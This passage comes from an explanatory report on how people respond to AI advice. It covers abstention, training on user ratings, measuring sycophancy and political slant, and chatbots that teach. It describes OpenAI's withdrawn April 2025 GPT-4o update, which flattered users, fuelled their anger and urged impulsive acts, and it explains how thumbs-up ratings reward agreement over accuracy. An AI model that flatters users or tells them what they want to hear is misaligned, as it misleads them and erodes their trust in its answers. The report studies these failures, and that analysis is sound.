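Self-rated experts were the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The fall among the other participants could be due to chance, but the effect of abstention differed reliably between the two groups. The quality of people's own first choices made no detectable difference to how they responded to abstention.

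Abstention seems to have stopped the experts from losing interest. Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance of the advice was about the same in both conditions before any abstention (57% and 61%). Afterwards, it fell to 41% among those who always got advice and rose slightly to 67% among those who sometimes didn't.

Greater trust in the remaining advice doesn't appear to explain this. Participants rated their confidence in each recommendation, and abstention did not raise the experts' confidence detectably more than other people's. This comparison would miss an equal rise in both groups. But Nahar and colleagues also found that people rated answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from one that never did.

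Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstention spared experts the work of comparing their own judgment with the AI's. Experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But in the researchers' analysis, this explained only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

The AI's advice was always sound, so the experts benefited from accepting more of it. The experiment can't show whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. The AI also abstained at random. A real system should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, which would improve the remaining advice and give users good reason to trust it more. But if a lender's chatbot declined the hard questions and was still wrong on 5% of the rest, users who accepted more of its answers would make more mistakes as well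 as more good decisions.

### How ratings reward agreement

Many companies train models partly on people's ratings of their replies. Raters compare replies, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reply that people rate highly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the causes of false answers that human raters prefer replies that agree with them. They also often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Training on these ratings can therefore make a model less likely to express doubt or to disagree with users.

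Suppose users state a view in each question, and 70% of these views are correct. They give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies that agree with them and 60% of replies that don't. A model that is always right agrees with 70% of users and gets a thumbs-up from 81% of them (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60). A model that always agrees gets a thumbs-up from 90%, so training on these ratings would favour it even though 30% of its answers are wrong.

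The accurate model gets better ratings than the flattering one only if users catch enough of the flattering model's errors. If they give a thumbs-down to every error they catch, they have to catch more than a third of them. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people overrode only a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers. Because users reward the errors they fail to notice, uncritical acceptance can help produce flattering models as well as result from them.

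### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

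OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory of past chats, and called its explanation an early assessment. It is therefore uncertain how much user ratings contributed to the problem.

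The warning signs before launch were weak. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and went ahead because the other results were positive. Afterwards it promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In its account, OpenAI gave neither a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version nor a score that would block a future one.

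### Measuring sycophancy and slant

Sycophancy is hard to score because agreement is often correct. If users are right 70% of the time, an honest model should agree with them 70% of the time. A fairer test is to change only the user's stated view and count how often the answer changes with it. Conlon and Schwardmann's paired opening messages worked in much the same way.

Such scores also depend on how hard the simulated user pushes. In Naveed and Fain's test, a model instructed to put accuracy first still ended up wrong on nearly one question in five when the user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Instructions are also easier to add or remove than training.

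Political even-handedness needs a different test, because a model can lean the same way whoever is asking. An evaluator can ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage and the best case against it, then compare the two answers for quality and willingness to help. This works for questions of value, but equal treatment can be a mistake on questions of fact. If 30 of one party's last 100 claims were false and 20 of the other party's last 100 were, an accurate model should reject 30 of the first party's claims and 20 of the second's, and a test that rewarded equal numbers of rejections would penalise it.

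The choice of test can also change how slanted a model appears. Grok and OpenAI's model looked strongly partisan when researchers made them pick candidates in the midterms, but when people rated models' answers to ordinary political questions, the lean varied by issue. The forced choice shows which way a model leans when it can't decline. The rated answers are closer to what users see, but the ratings measure approval, and people may approve of an answer because it flatters their side.

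A less slanted model would give partisans fewer false answers that suit their views, but it wouldn't stop them from rejecting true answers they dislike. They also may not notice that the model has changed. Warnings about ChatGPT's politics made it about a quarter less persuasive without any change to the model, so people could keep thinking a model is biased after the bias is gone.

### Is a model that disagrees believed or abandoned?

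People often believe a chatbot that tells them they are wrong. In Rani, Danry and colleagues' *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, presented in 2026, people judged whether news items were real and then discussed them with a chatbot. Those who started with the wrong judgment changed it in 81% of conversations. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' participants also often changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. Participants in both studies had little reason to defend their first answer, and people may give up a long-held political view less easily.

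Repeated disagreement doesn't necessarily make users less willing to accept advice. Among the self-rated experts who always got financial advice, Wolczynski and colleagues found that those who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. There were only about 50 or 60 of these experts, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

User ratings are less encouraging. Naveed and Fain's participants gave lower satisfaction and trust ratings to the model that put accuracy first, and OpenAI's test users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o. But people can dislike a chatbot and keep using it. To learn whether users would leave, a company would have to follow them for months while they were free to choose another chatbot. In Rani and colleagues' study, 28 of the 105 people recruited dropped out before the end, but everyone used the same chatbot, so they may have left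 for reasons unrelated to its disagreement.

Disagreement also has to be accurate to be useful. If a company simply trained a model to contradict users more often, a user who was right 70% of the time would hear more false objections than true ones, and would soon have good reason to ignore them all.

### The errors that remain

Users have a harder time catching an error from a model that is usually right. The students in Jones and colleagues' study, for example, were easier to mislead after feedback showed that their adviser was reliable. Abstention may make errors even harder to catch. In the example of 100 questions, the model declines the doubtful ones, and the four errors that remain are in answers it rated 95% likely to be correct, so it gives them without a hedge.

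Even so, users usually end up with fewer errors. The number of wrong answers they adopt is the number the model gives multiplied by the follow rate for wrong answers. In the example, abstention cuts the model's wrong answers from 18 to 4. If users followed 80% of the wrong answers before, they adopted about 14. Now they can adopt at most 4, even if they stop checking altogether. The follow rate would have to rise to four and a half times its earlier level to cancel the gain, which is possible only if it started below about 22%.

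When people check carefully, a more reliable model can still leave them with as many errors. In Lijo's example, the user catches about 96% of errors when a fifth of drafts are wrong, but checks less as the drafts improve, so just as many errors get through. Improvements in reliability may therefore help careless users most. Auditors and pharmacists may save time without becoming more accurate, unless their employers require them to keep checking as thoroughly.

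Users may also give a more reliable model more important work. Someone who once asked it for recipes may start asking about her pension, where one wrong answer can lose her more money than many failed recipes would.

### Models that answer and models that teach

Users could catch more of the remaining errors if chatbots taught them how. Earlier research found that conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Rani and colleagues asked whether such conversations also make people better at judging new claims on their own.

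The analysis covered 67 people who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four news headlines with images, half real and half fabricated, and then discussed each one with a chatbot for up to nine rounds. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, searched the web and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. Participants judged the same items again, then new ones without help.

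Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help, but the gain didn't carry over to judgments participants made without it. At the start of the last session, before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items at the end of each session, unaided accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of that drop came from fabricated items, and accuracy on real news held steady.

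Rani and colleagues classified 27% of participants as initially sceptical of the AI but later convinced that it had taught them to spot false news. Participants' test scores contradicted their written comments, which is a reason to doubt users' reports that a chatbot has made them more discerning.

The study gives stronger evidence that the conversations failed to build skill than that they damaged it. It had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. The sharpest fall came at the end of sessions, when people were tired and had just lost the chatbot's help. The researchers also removed the six items, out of 55, that their system misjudged, so the 21-point gain is larger than users could expect from a chatbot that sometimes argues for the wrong answer.

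Every participant talked to a chatbot that argued for an answer, so the evidence about models that teach comes from differences between conversations. Where the chatbot asked more guiding questions, people later did better at spotting fabricated news on their own (a correlation of 0.29, with p = 0.047). Rani and colleagues suggest that such questions build skill. But the questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before talking to the chatbot in each session, so people who were already good at the task may have had conversations that led to more guiding questions. The researchers also compared many conversational strategies with several measures of accuracy, so a few weak correlations would turn up by chance.

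Teaching also has a drawback. While using the chatbot, people were slightly less accurate when it asked guiding questions, though this link was not reliable. A student who will face the same kind of problem for years may gladly accept that. But a parent giving a child medicine tonight needs the correct dose with the packet's instructions beside it, or a plain admission that the chatbot doesn't know.
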